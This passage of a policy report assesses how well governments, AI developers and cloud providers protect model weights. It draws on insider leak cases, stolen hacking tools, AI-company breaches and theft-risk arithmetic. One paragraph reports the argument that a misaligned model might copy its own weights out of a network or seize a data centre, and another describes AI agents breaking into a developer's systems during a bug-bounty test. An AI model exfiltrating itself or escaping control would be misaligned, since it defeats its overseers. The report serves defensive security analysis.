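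Jack Teixeira's case shows how a need-to-know rule can fail even when colleagues notice the problem. Teixeira, a junior airman, maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a TS/SCI clearance and access to JWICS, the main Top Secret network. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), he began posting classified information to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform, as early as February 2022. The FBI arrested him about 14 months later, in April 2023, and he eventually pleaded guilty.

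People in the unit knew of up to four incidents before the arrest:

- In July or August 2022 someone saw him reading intelligence that he didn't need for his work.
- In September a colleague saw him copying something onto a sticky note. Supervisors told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did.
- In October he discussed what seemed to be Top Secret details at a briefing, and his superiors ordered him to stop his research.
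- In January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

After the last incident, security officials heard only a heavily toned-down version of what had happened. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people had deliberately failed to report what they knew. Some had feared that security officials might "overreact". The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people after the investigation, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

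Many people in the unit wrongly believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything on JWICS. The unit had encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. On some nights the only people in the building were a crew of three, who were there mainly to watch the air conditioning and answer the phones. They could print as much as they liked without anyone noticing.

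The inspector general pointed out that a technician needs access to the machines but not to the intelligence on them. The same is true of model weights. Confidential computing could use hardware to keep technicians from reading the weights, so a site would not have to rely on junior staff to report a friend.

Insider cases have continued since then. Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*), the office that was supposed to catch people like Teixeira. The FBI arrested him in May 2025 after he left material at a prearranged spot, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. Counter-intelligence worked in this case, as the FBI had set up the exchange itself to intercept the material (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty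 to trying to share classified info*). The public accounts don't make clear whether Laatsch broke a rule that his agency should have enforced.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested a CIA contractor with a Top Secret clearance. Prosecutors allege that the contractor repeatedly opened classified reports unrelated to the job and shared information with a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) adds that the recipient repeatedly posted classified information to an online publication. If the allegations are true, need-to-know restrictions failed much as they had with Teixeira.

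A site that holds model weights could avoid much of this risk by trusting very few people. Pellerin reported that in 2010 more than 90,000 people worked full time to maintain the US military's networks. If one in 10,000 of them stole secrets in a given year, the military could expect about nine thefts a year. At the same rate, a site where only 20 people could copy the weights would expect one theft every 500 years. The real risk would be higher because a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on those 20 people, though they would also be much easier to watch than 90,000.

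### What happened to stolen hacking tools

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. Stealing a hacking tool is different from stealing a document because the thief can use the tool, and the owner can't switch it off. Nobody has explained publicly how the group got the tools, so it is impossible to say whether an insider or an outsider took them, or which rule failed.

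One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. NotPetya, which used the same tool a month later, caused more than $10 billion in damage.

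Theft for money can stay hidden longer, because the buyer has no reason to publish anything. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He took them from the company's secure network between April 2022 and August 2025, according to a release with the same title from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. He kept dealing with the broker after the FBI interviewed him about the thefts.

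Williams received $1.3 million for tools whose theft cost the company $35 million. A state that wanted a frontier model might likewise pay an insider a tiny fraction of what the model was worth. RAND assumes that a state hacking group can spend well over $1.3 million on one routine operation. The two releases don't explain how the files got past the secure network's controls.

Google found another set of tools, called Coruna, that contained 23 exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) for breaking into iPhones. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the tools' movement between groups during 2025. In February a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of the set. By summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not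 establish how the tools had spread.

Coruna, an iPhone hacking tool, may have started as an American government tool, according to researchers cited in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, by the security writer Schneier, reports that two former employees of the contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of it. They spoke anonymously, so their account is weaker evidence than a court record. If they are right, a tool built for a government ended up with thieves who had no connection to that government.

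The table compares these tools with a frontier model.

| Files | Size | Who needs the files themselves | What happened after they got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tools | Not public | Developers and hacking teams | WannaCry and NotPetya |
| CIA tools | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes taken, including documents | Developers on a shared network | WikiLeaks published descriptions of 35 tools and some source code |
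| Contractor's components | Eight components; size not public | The contractor's staff and government customers | Sale to a Russian broker; further use not public |
| Coruna | 23 exploits; one add-on module is 257 kilobytes | Whoever attacks a phone | Spies and then criminals reused them |
| A frontier model | About 2 terabytes | The servers and a few administrators | No confirmed theft from a government site |

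A 2-terabyte model is nearly eight million times as large as that Coruna module. The model can also be used without leaving the building. By contrast, each time someone uses a hacking tool, they send part of it to the target, where a researcher or rival may capture it, which is how Google recovered Coruna.

The CIA case suggests that large size helps protect files, although it isn't enough on its own. The agency kept the final versions of its tools in a "Gold" folder of several terabytes. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have this folder, partly because its size made it harder to export. The folder was also better protected, and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools even though the folder contained newer ones that were easier to use.

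The task force estimated that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes were stolen. For a 2-terabyte model, that range runs from 9 percent of one copy to 17 full copies. The agency could not narrow the range because it had not monitored the network. A classified site with the same gaps could lose an entire model without being able to tell.

Stolen hacking tools are probably easier to deal with than stolen model weights. A software company can patch the flaw that a tool exploits, and Coruna no longer works against the latest version of the iPhone's operating system. No patch can disable a stolen model. Even an old model can harm people whose defences are out of date, just as Coruna still works on older phones. Thieves can also adapt what they steal. The criminals in China used Coruna with software that searched for cryptocurrency wallets, and a thief with model weights could train the model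 for a new purpose.

The CIA task force criticised the hacking unit for having no plan to limit the damage if its tools got out. For a model, such a plan might include a list of the software flaws the model can find, so that the government could warn the companies that make the software before an attacker used them. The plan would have to be ready before any theft, because a theft can go unnoticed, as it did at the CIA, which learned of its loss a year after it happened.

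### What the public can learn from audits

Very few audits of classified systems are public. The CIA report became available only because it was evidence in a court case over the stolen tools. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The excerpt contains about nine pages of a report at least 49 pages long, and large parts of those nine pages are blank.

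The public part of GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, is even less informative about network security. The number of priority recommendations for the office fell from 14 in May 2025 to six a year later, mostly because GAO removed the priority label from eight of them. The office had implemented only one, and GAO had added a new one. The letter lists two areas that need attention, staff vetting and the management of programmes across the agencies. Weak vetting matters for model weights because classified sites rely heavily on clearances.

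There is more public evidence about the Defense Department, but most of it covers a different kind of system. GAO's 2025 review covered 24 business programmes, which handle matters such as pay, health care and contracts. Besides the four without a zero trust plan, GAO found two with no approved cybersecurity strategy. It gathered much of its information through a questionnaire and did not test whether an intruder could get in. These results are almost no help in judging the security of a Top Secret network.

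The Energy Department's inspector general publishes reviews of the department's unclassified cybersecurity. There seem to be no comparable public reviews of the classified networks at the nuclear weapons labs, so outsiders have no audit of the kind of network that now hosts Venado.

Some secrecy is necessary, but it distorts the public record of breaches. Leaks to journalists are probably overrepresented because they become public quickly, while theft for a foreign state may never appear. The CIA task force admitted that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign government instead of publishing them, the agency might still not know about the theft.

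### The evidence that isolation works

Classified networks seem to have escaped several intrusions that spread widely through unclassified ones. After the SolarWinds attack in 2020, the Energy Department said the malware had reached only its business networks and had not affected its national security work, including the work of its nuclear weapons agency, NNSA. After the SharePoint attacks of 2025, which reached NNSA's unclassified systems, the department said it knew of no loss of classified information.

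The second statement is weaker than the first because it doesn't say that the classified networks were untouched. The department itself made both statements, soon after the attacks. Still, the statements are consistent with how the attacks worked, since both attacks depended on an internet connection. Even the 2008 worm, which got into classified networks, may have failed because it had no such connection.

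This is good evidence that separate networks stop many remote attacks, including some by leading state hackers, but weaker evidence that they would stop an operation that a state designed specifically for an isolated network. RAND's experts thought a top-priority state operation was much more likely than a routine one to reach such a network, and a frontier model might be valuable enough to justify the greater effort.

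Isolating systems did not lead to faster detection of insiders. The CIA took about a year to discover the theft from its network, roughly as long as OPM took to discover the breach of its unclassified network, and Williams stole components for more than three years. Weight files therefore need monitoring even when they are kept in a guarded building on a separate network.

### What isolation costs

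Someone has to check every software fix before it crosses the air gap, and the delay gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws. RAND cites SamSam, a program that criminals used between 2015 and 2018 to exploit flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. Most such criminals can't reach an isolated site, but an insider or a worm on a flash drive can exploit old flaws there too.

AI software makes the problem worse because it changes quickly and often has weak security. In January 2024, researchers found four critical flaws in MLflow, a platform for managing AI models. AI systems now find flaws faster than some companies can fix them, so a backlog at the transfer point is more dangerous than it was. However, waiting gives others time to discover a tampered update before it reaches the site.

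New models arrive late too. If a developer releases a new version every two months and approval takes three, the site will always be at least one version behind. The Defense Department used to be far slower, taking an average of 81 months in 2010 to field a new computer system after funding it, according to Lynn. The rapid delivery of o3 to Los Alamos shows that a government lab can move much faster when it wants to. An agency can also decide that an older model is good enough, which gives thieves less to steal.

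Repairs are harder on an isolated network. Under RAND's SL5, staff may not connect an outside device even to fix an urgent fault, so users have to accept that the model will sometimes be unavailable. An attacker may break a service hoping that somebody in a hurry will plug in a laptop. A site that can't tolerate a few days without its model will be under constant pressure to make exceptions.

It also needs engineers who understand large AI models and hold the right clearances. There seems to be no public count of such people, but they are probably scarce, since many technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens. A site without enough of them might have cleared administrators follow instructions from uncleared experts, which would recreate the problem with Microsoft's digital escorts.

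Classification also limits outside testing. An ordinary company can pay strangers to report flaws in its systems, and RAND recommends this from SL2 upwards. A classified site can use only cleared testers, who are fewer and may have worked on similar systems. It could recover some of the benefit by building an unclassified copy of the system, with the same hardware and software but an open-weight model, and inviting outsiders to attack it. They could test nearly everything except the real site's building, staff and specific settings.

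## How secure are AI companies and commercial clouds?

AI companies have some advantages over government agencies in protecting model weights, but no public evidence shows that any of them could stop a determined foreign state from stealing the weights. The available evidence is mostly the companies' own statements and a few incidents. The two best-known leaks of weights both came from copies that a developer had given to outsiders, and a developer also gives a copy to an outsider when a government hosts its model.

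### Promises and estimates

In May 2025 Anthropic described the security measures in its ASL-3 standard, the third level on the company's own scale of precautions. They include limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people, control over which programs may run on staff computers, and procedures for managing system changes. A thief who took over an engineer's laptop would have to run a program that the laptop doesn't allow, get a second employee's approval, and then get a very large file past the bandwidth limit.

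Anthropic designed these measures to protect weights against "non-state threat actors". This goal roughly matches that of RAND's SL3 and does not cover foreign intelligence services. Anthropic also expected the first version to have faults. It may have strengthened the measures since, and other developers' controls may be better or worse.

The promises are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own policy when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic first published its scaling policy in September 2023, committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In February 2026 it restructured the policy to deal with practical problems, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Government agencies, by contrast, can't rewrite FISMA, although many fail to meet it.

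In the main outside estimate, also from May 2025, Thiergart put most frontier companies between SL2 and SL3 but said that some seemed to be "at a much lower security point". Weights were still sometimes on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, so a company that allowed this had not reached SL2. Companies have had a year and a half to improve since then, but attackers now have much better AI models too.

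### Why a popular product is hard to seal

A developer that sells its model to the public can't use the tightest limits on outgoing data. If a million people use a model at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, or about 200 bytes, the service sends out 200 megabytes a second. At that rate, it would take about eight minutes to reach the yearly limit of 100 gigabytes that RAND suggested for a 2-terabyte model at SL4. That stream could carry the whole model out in less than three hours.

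The developer can instead limit how fast each server sends data. If 10,000 servers share the work, each needs to send only 20 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a thief who controlled one server would need more than three years to copy the model, but a thief who controlled 1,000 could take a different piece from each and finish in about 28 hours. The limit works only if the servers don't share a weakness, such as one administrator account that can log in to all of them.

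A government site is easier to protect because it has fewer users. With 1,000 people using the model at once, it would send out 200 kilobytes a second, and a thief hiding the weights in that traffic would need about 116 days to steal them. Even this site would exceed RAND's yearly total within a week if it stayed that busy.

### Break-ins through suppliers

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of DOGE had founded Cathedral months earlier. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

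Anthropic called this a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral turned to the business software only after trying for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failing. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. Anthropic also said its model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were not compromised, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026).

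The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the threat to national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, to read a draft of Cathedral's findings. He thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

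Both companies had reasons to present the story in their own favor. Cathedral sells security tools and has contracts with at least three federal agencies. Anthropic was about three weeks from a stock market debut that valued it at roughly $2 trillion, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026).

Both accounts could be true, though, because Anthropic may guard its weights well and its office software badly. The break-in is weak evidence about the barrier between the office software and the weights, because a tester who takes as little data as possible doesn't find out how far a thief could go. The office data would also be useful to a thief, since salary records and chat messages can reveal who works with the weights, what they complain about and who might accept a bribe.

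Suppliers were also the weak point in April 2026, when outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the outsiders had been using it continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, said a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

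Tom's Hardware traced the access to two earlier breaches. Hackers compromised LiteLLM, a tool that connects other software to AI models. Another group used that compromise to get into Mercor, an AI recruitment company that also handles data for AI developers. That group allegedly stole about 4 terabytes of data. The outsiders reached Mythos with the help of knowledge from the Mercor breach.

These people could use the model, but neither account suggests that they had its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

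The hacking group TeamPCP, which Tom's Hardware links to the LiteLLM attack, also stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French developer Mistral. It threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach through a contaminated software development kit but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details may be inaccurate.

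### Employees

Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company's systems between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded it to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August, the judge acquitted Ding of espionage because the evidence didn't prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026; Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing, and the US State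 Department has sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Most people see the company as a leader in security, as Thiergart noted, yet the theft went on there for 11 months. The judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", so a careful spy might have been much more successful.

Ding took documents, which are far easier to smuggle out than weights. If a page of plain text takes up 3 kilobytes, 2,000 pages take up 6 megabytes. A thief could send that out in 15 hours even under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND gave as an example for SL3. Limits on outgoing data therefore do little to protect a company's research secrets, which may be as valuable as its current model.

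The other case is still before the courts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The complaint alleges that cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates and that the engineer was not authorized to attend meetings there, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

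OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had evidence of plans to plant more devices. The conference room had no security camera at the time.

Prosecutors say the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). The defence lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, intercepting spoken communications (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026).

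If the allegations are true, OpenAI deserves credit for finding the device within days, but the person who planted it had worked there for 14 months. A microphone could pick up which models exist, where the company keeps them and who is in charge of them, though it can't copy a weight file.

### The leaked weights

In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with many outside researchers who applied for access, and somebody soon posted the files online. The leak was closer to a violation of the access terms than to a break-in at Meta.

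The Mistral leak of January 2024 is the closest precedent for a leak of a government's copy of a model. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. In most early tests, the model did at least as well as the strongest model Mistral had released openly.

In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked the model, which matches the reports that the copy came from a customer. He also said that it was an old model which Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral may have guarded it much less closely than its best models, so the leak doesn't show how well a developer's strictest security would work.

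The thief didn't need special skill. The leaked version was compressed, and at four bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify whose copy leaked. The watermark didn't prevent the leak, and identifying the customer couldn't recover the files.

A government could reduce this risk in ways that Mistral's customer probably couldn't. It could use staff with security clearances, threaten them with prison and keep the files on hardware that nobody can read directly. But the developer still wouldn't choose, pay or supervise the government's staff.

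| Incident | Where the failure began | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee | Confidential documents |
| Meta, 2023 | A copy shared with outside researchers | Model weights |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | Weights of an older model |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A supplier | Use of a restricted model |
| Mistral, May 2026 | A contaminated software kit | Source code and training data |
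| OpenAI, September 2026 | An employee, according to prosecutors | Unclear; no sign of weights |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Business software from other companies | Business data |

None of these cases began with a direct attack on the machines where a developer keeps its best weights. Those machines may be well defended, attackers may have found easier targets, or successful attacks may have gone unnoticed. The cases still show that a developer's security depends heavily on its suppliers and on everyone who receives a copy of the weights.

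### Commercial clouds

Many AI developers rent computers from cloud companies or let those companies sell access to their models. The biggest cloud companies have far more security staff than most government agencies and have defended large data centres for years. But their many customers share login systems and software, so one flaw can expose all of them, as the 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key did.

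These clouds now include new AI software, some of it insecure. Matthews reported in November 2026 that the security firm Alt Security had bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. The firm was studying tools built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other systems. Companies had released fixes for five flaws the firm had made public, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed. The researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

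An ordinary cloud also has trouble meeting RAND's rule that third parties must never have access to the weights at SL4 and above, because a cloud company is a third party, just as a government is. A developer could meet the rule by using confidential computing or running its own data centre. A developer that already lets a cloud company's staff handle readable copies of the weights can't consistently refuse a government site by arguing that outsiders must never see them. It could still refuse because each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

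### Where companies do better

Most of an AI developer's machines are only a few years old, whereas government departments often depend on legacy systems, as the British audit found. A developer can also design a network around a small number of weight files, while most departments have many jobs besides guarding one kind of file.

Companies can also pay more and hire faster than governments. An AI company can offer security specialists shares and doesn't have to wait for a budget vote, whereas the British government has struggled to fill its cybersecurity posts.

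AI companies can also act quickly. After the Cathedral break-in, Anthropic switched off the faulty business software until its supplier confirmed a fix. An agency may find that harder if other offices depend on the software or if its contract slows changes. OpenAI used its own models to analyse the recording device and trace its origin. Developers can also use their newest models to search for flaws before anyone else has access to those models.

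Developers also have a direct financial reason to protect their models, because a stolen model could help competitors and embarrass the company in front of its customers. If an agency loses a developer's weights, it has lost property that belongs to the developer.

### Where companies do worse

A company has a financial reason to prevent only the part of the harm that it would bear itself. Suppose a security measure costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the measure saves the company an average of $100 million a year, so it has no business reason to pay for the measure. If criminals with the stolen model would do another $50 billion of damage to other people, the measure would save society an average of $600 million a year, twice its cost. An agency wouldn't bear most of that damage either, but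 it doesn't have shareholders or competitors pushing it to release the next model sooner.

Developers also make money by offering their models over the internet, so they have to accept requests from strangers, while a classified site can refuse every outside connection. Their engineers need remote access because they expect to work in cities, far from the data centres. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get all the leading engineers to move to the desert to be near the machines.

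Limiting access to a model is difficult during research because the scientists developing it need to change it, run it and find out why it fails. A site that only runs a finished model doesn't have this problem. RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights should therefore be much easier for a government host to follow than for the company that trained the model.

Companies have less power than governments to check their staff and investigate suspicious employees. They can carry out background checks, but they can't search intelligence files or put an employee under surveillance outside work, and OpenAI had to call in the FBI. Hiring only Americans wouldn't prevent leaks, since Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira were all Americans with security clearances.

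Developers run their newest AI models inside their own networks, where the models write code and change systems. Thiergart argued that companies should treat these models as a new type of insider threat, because a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights out of the network or take control of a data centre. A government host that gave a model broad permissions would also face this risk, but the developer faces it first, before anyone has tested the model much.

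Companies also have few duties to tell the public about security incidents. Newspapers reported both the Mythos access and the Cathedral break-in, and prosecutors published the cases against the Google and OpenAI engineers. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it has to tell investors about incidents serious enough to affect its value. This requirement might not cover the theft of an older model it no longer sells, even if the model could still help someone break into a hospital's computers.

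## Would government hosting make theft more or less likely?

Whether government hosting makes theft more likely depends on whether the government receives an extra copy of the weights or the only copy. An extra copy gives thieves one more place to try, however secure the site is. Moving the only copy makes theft less likely if the new site is more secure than the old one. At Los Alamos, the government has an extra copy of o3, because OpenAI kept its own.

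### The arithmetic of extra copies

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the developer's copy has a 10 percent chance of theft in a given year. (Nobody knows the real figure for any developer.) If the developer's chance is p, the government site's is q, and the two are independent, the chance that a thief gets the weights from at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Chance of theft at the government site | Total if the site holds an extra copy | Total if the site holds the only copy |
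|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.8% | 2% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 30% | 37% | 30% |

If a government site holds an extra copy of the weights, the total risk of theft can't fall below the developer's own 10 percent, even if the site is excellent. Moving the only copy to the excellent site would cut the risk to 2 percent, and moving it to the worst of the three sites would raise the risk to 30 percent.

Keeping the weights only on the government's site is hard, though, because the developer has to hold them while it trains and tests the model. If it keeps them for the first three months of the year and then hands its only copy to the government's site, where the annual chance of theft is 2 percent, the chance of theft over the whole year is about 4 percent. A developer that wants to keep selling the model can't hand over its only copy unless its customers use the model through the government's site.

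An extra copy adds the most risk when the developer's own security is good. If the developer's copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, adding a government copy with a 10 percent chance raises the total to 10.9 percent, and nearly all of that risk is at the government site. If the developer's copy has a 50 percent chance, the same government copy raises the total only to 55 percent. A developer with poor security therefore has a weak case for refusing a government a copy on security grounds.

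The two risks are rarely independent, because the sites may share software, suppliers or staff. Suppose each site has a 10 percent chance of theft, but half of that comes from one supplier whose failure would expose both. The chance of at least one theft is then about 15 percent, compared with 19 percent if the risks were independent, and a second theft of the same file gives the thief nothing more. This lower total is not a good reason to share suppliers, because a supplier with access to both sites is a more attractive target, and a foreign service that recruits one engineer who works at both can steal from whichever is easier. An intruder at the government site may also find names and logins that help them reach the developer's newer models.

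However much the two sites' risks overlap, the total risk of theft is at least the larger of the two and at most their sum. If the risks are 10 and 30 percent, the total is between 30 and 40 percent. The security of the weaker site therefore matters much more than the degree of overlap.

A government that collects models from several developers also creates the risk that a single theft takes them all. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing their model in a given year, and each gives a copy to the same government site, where there is a 2 percent chance that a thief takes everything. The risk to each model rises only to 11.8 percent, but the chance of losing all five rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 50.

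### When an extra copy is worth the risk

An agency with its own copy is less exposed to interruptions like the one in June 2026, when export controls cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department's order barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access without a licence, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it switched its Mythos and Fable models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted about 100 companies and federal agencies that used Mythos 5.

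Secret data is another reason for the government to host its own copy of a model. If analysts can't send their files to a commercial service and have no model of their own, they have to do without or use a weaker open-weight model. Testing can also justify a copy. The developer can switch off a model's safeguards for testers on its own servers, but then the government would have to send its classified test questions to those servers.

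These benefits have to outweigh the added risk. If a theft would do $20 billion of damage, an extra copy at a 2 percent site adds $360 million a year in expected losses. An extra copy at a 30 percent site adds $5.4 billion, which is probably more than any ordinary office task is worth.

### Three kinds of hosting compared

In the table below, (E) marks cells based mainly on documented cases or rules, and (J) marks those based mainly on judgement. Most of the evidence is American.

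| | Civilian government hosting | National-security hosting | Commercial hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacker it would probably stop | Opportunists; state hackers have often got in (J) | States attacking remotely as routine work, but not as a top priority (J) | Criminal groups, at the best developers (J) |
| Insider controls | Weak in the best-documented case, where a Treasury bureau fully applied none of five access controls (E) | Strict vetting, but poor monitoring at the CIA and in an Air National Guard unit (E) | Uneven; a Google engineer took documents for 11 months (E) |
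| Speed of repair | Slow; agencies leave some known weaknesses open for years (E) | Slow, because someone must check each fix before it crosses the gap (J) | Fast on the company's own systems, slower when a supplier must fix the flaw (J) |
| Outside scrutiny | Yearly reviews and GAO audits, many of them public, though agencies can withhold records (E) | Cleared auditors, who publish almost nothing (E) | Mostly assessors and testers the company chooses (E) |
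| Exposure to override | High; a presidential order opened unclassified systems to DOGE (E) | High; the president also commands these sites, and fewer people would find out (J) | Executives can override safeguards; officials can restrict a model but don't hold the files (J) |
| Duty to disclose | Usually to people whose data leaks; probably not to the public if only weights leak (J) | Usually none to the public (J) | To California for some serious incidents, and to investors if the company's shares trade publicly (E) |

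The top row matters most for theft and has the weakest evidence. Nobody has published a test of a real system for storing model weights under any of the three arrangements, so its entries are based on breaches of other data, the record of classified networks and one expert's estimate of the companies' security in May 2025.

California's disclosure requirement is also narrow. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as Mills notes. But the law counts stolen weights as a safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service stole its model.

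Based on the table, an extra copy on an ordinary civilian network would probably carry at least as much risk as the developer's own copy, and perhaps much more. A dedicated classified site could well be safer than the developer against remote attacks. Whether it would also be safer against insiders depends on how many people can read the files, which the type of hosting doesn't determine.

### The argument that only a state can stop a state

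Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national AI project in a series of essays in June 2024. The essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans, which he expected to follow.

Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that government hosting would make theft less likely. It predicts that once China's leaders understand what AGI is worth, their intelligence services will make stealing the weights their top priority and spend billions of dollars on it. In its view, companies can't withstand that, since state hackers regularly get into even Microsoft. Only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres like military bases and draw on the NSA's knowledge of state attacks.

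In his essay, Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights even if private companies ran a crash security programme. The expert said that reducing the chance of theft to single digits would require "more or less, a government project". The essay doesn't explain how the expert reached this estimate.

The proposed measures go well beyond today's government hosting. They include isolated data centres for running models as well as training them, researchers who work inside SCIFs, and constant penetration testing by the NSA or a similar body. The weights would be moved to the new site rather than copied there, so theft would become less likely if the site was secure enough. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* adds that the government would not have to nationalise the companies. It could work with them as the Pentagon works with Boeing or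 Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies.

Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect. The essay's list of successful state attacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government and the infiltration of an isolated nuclear weapons programme. These examples support the claim that state hackers are formidable, but they also show that governments have failed to stop them.

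Others have since made similar arguments. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab, but accepts that securing a national project would not be easy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping motivated states may be impossible without government help. That finding is weaker support for a national project than it seems, because a government can help guard files it doesn't hold.

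Some people want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with theft. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology "in the hands of oligarchs". A publicly owned site could address this objection and still have poor security.

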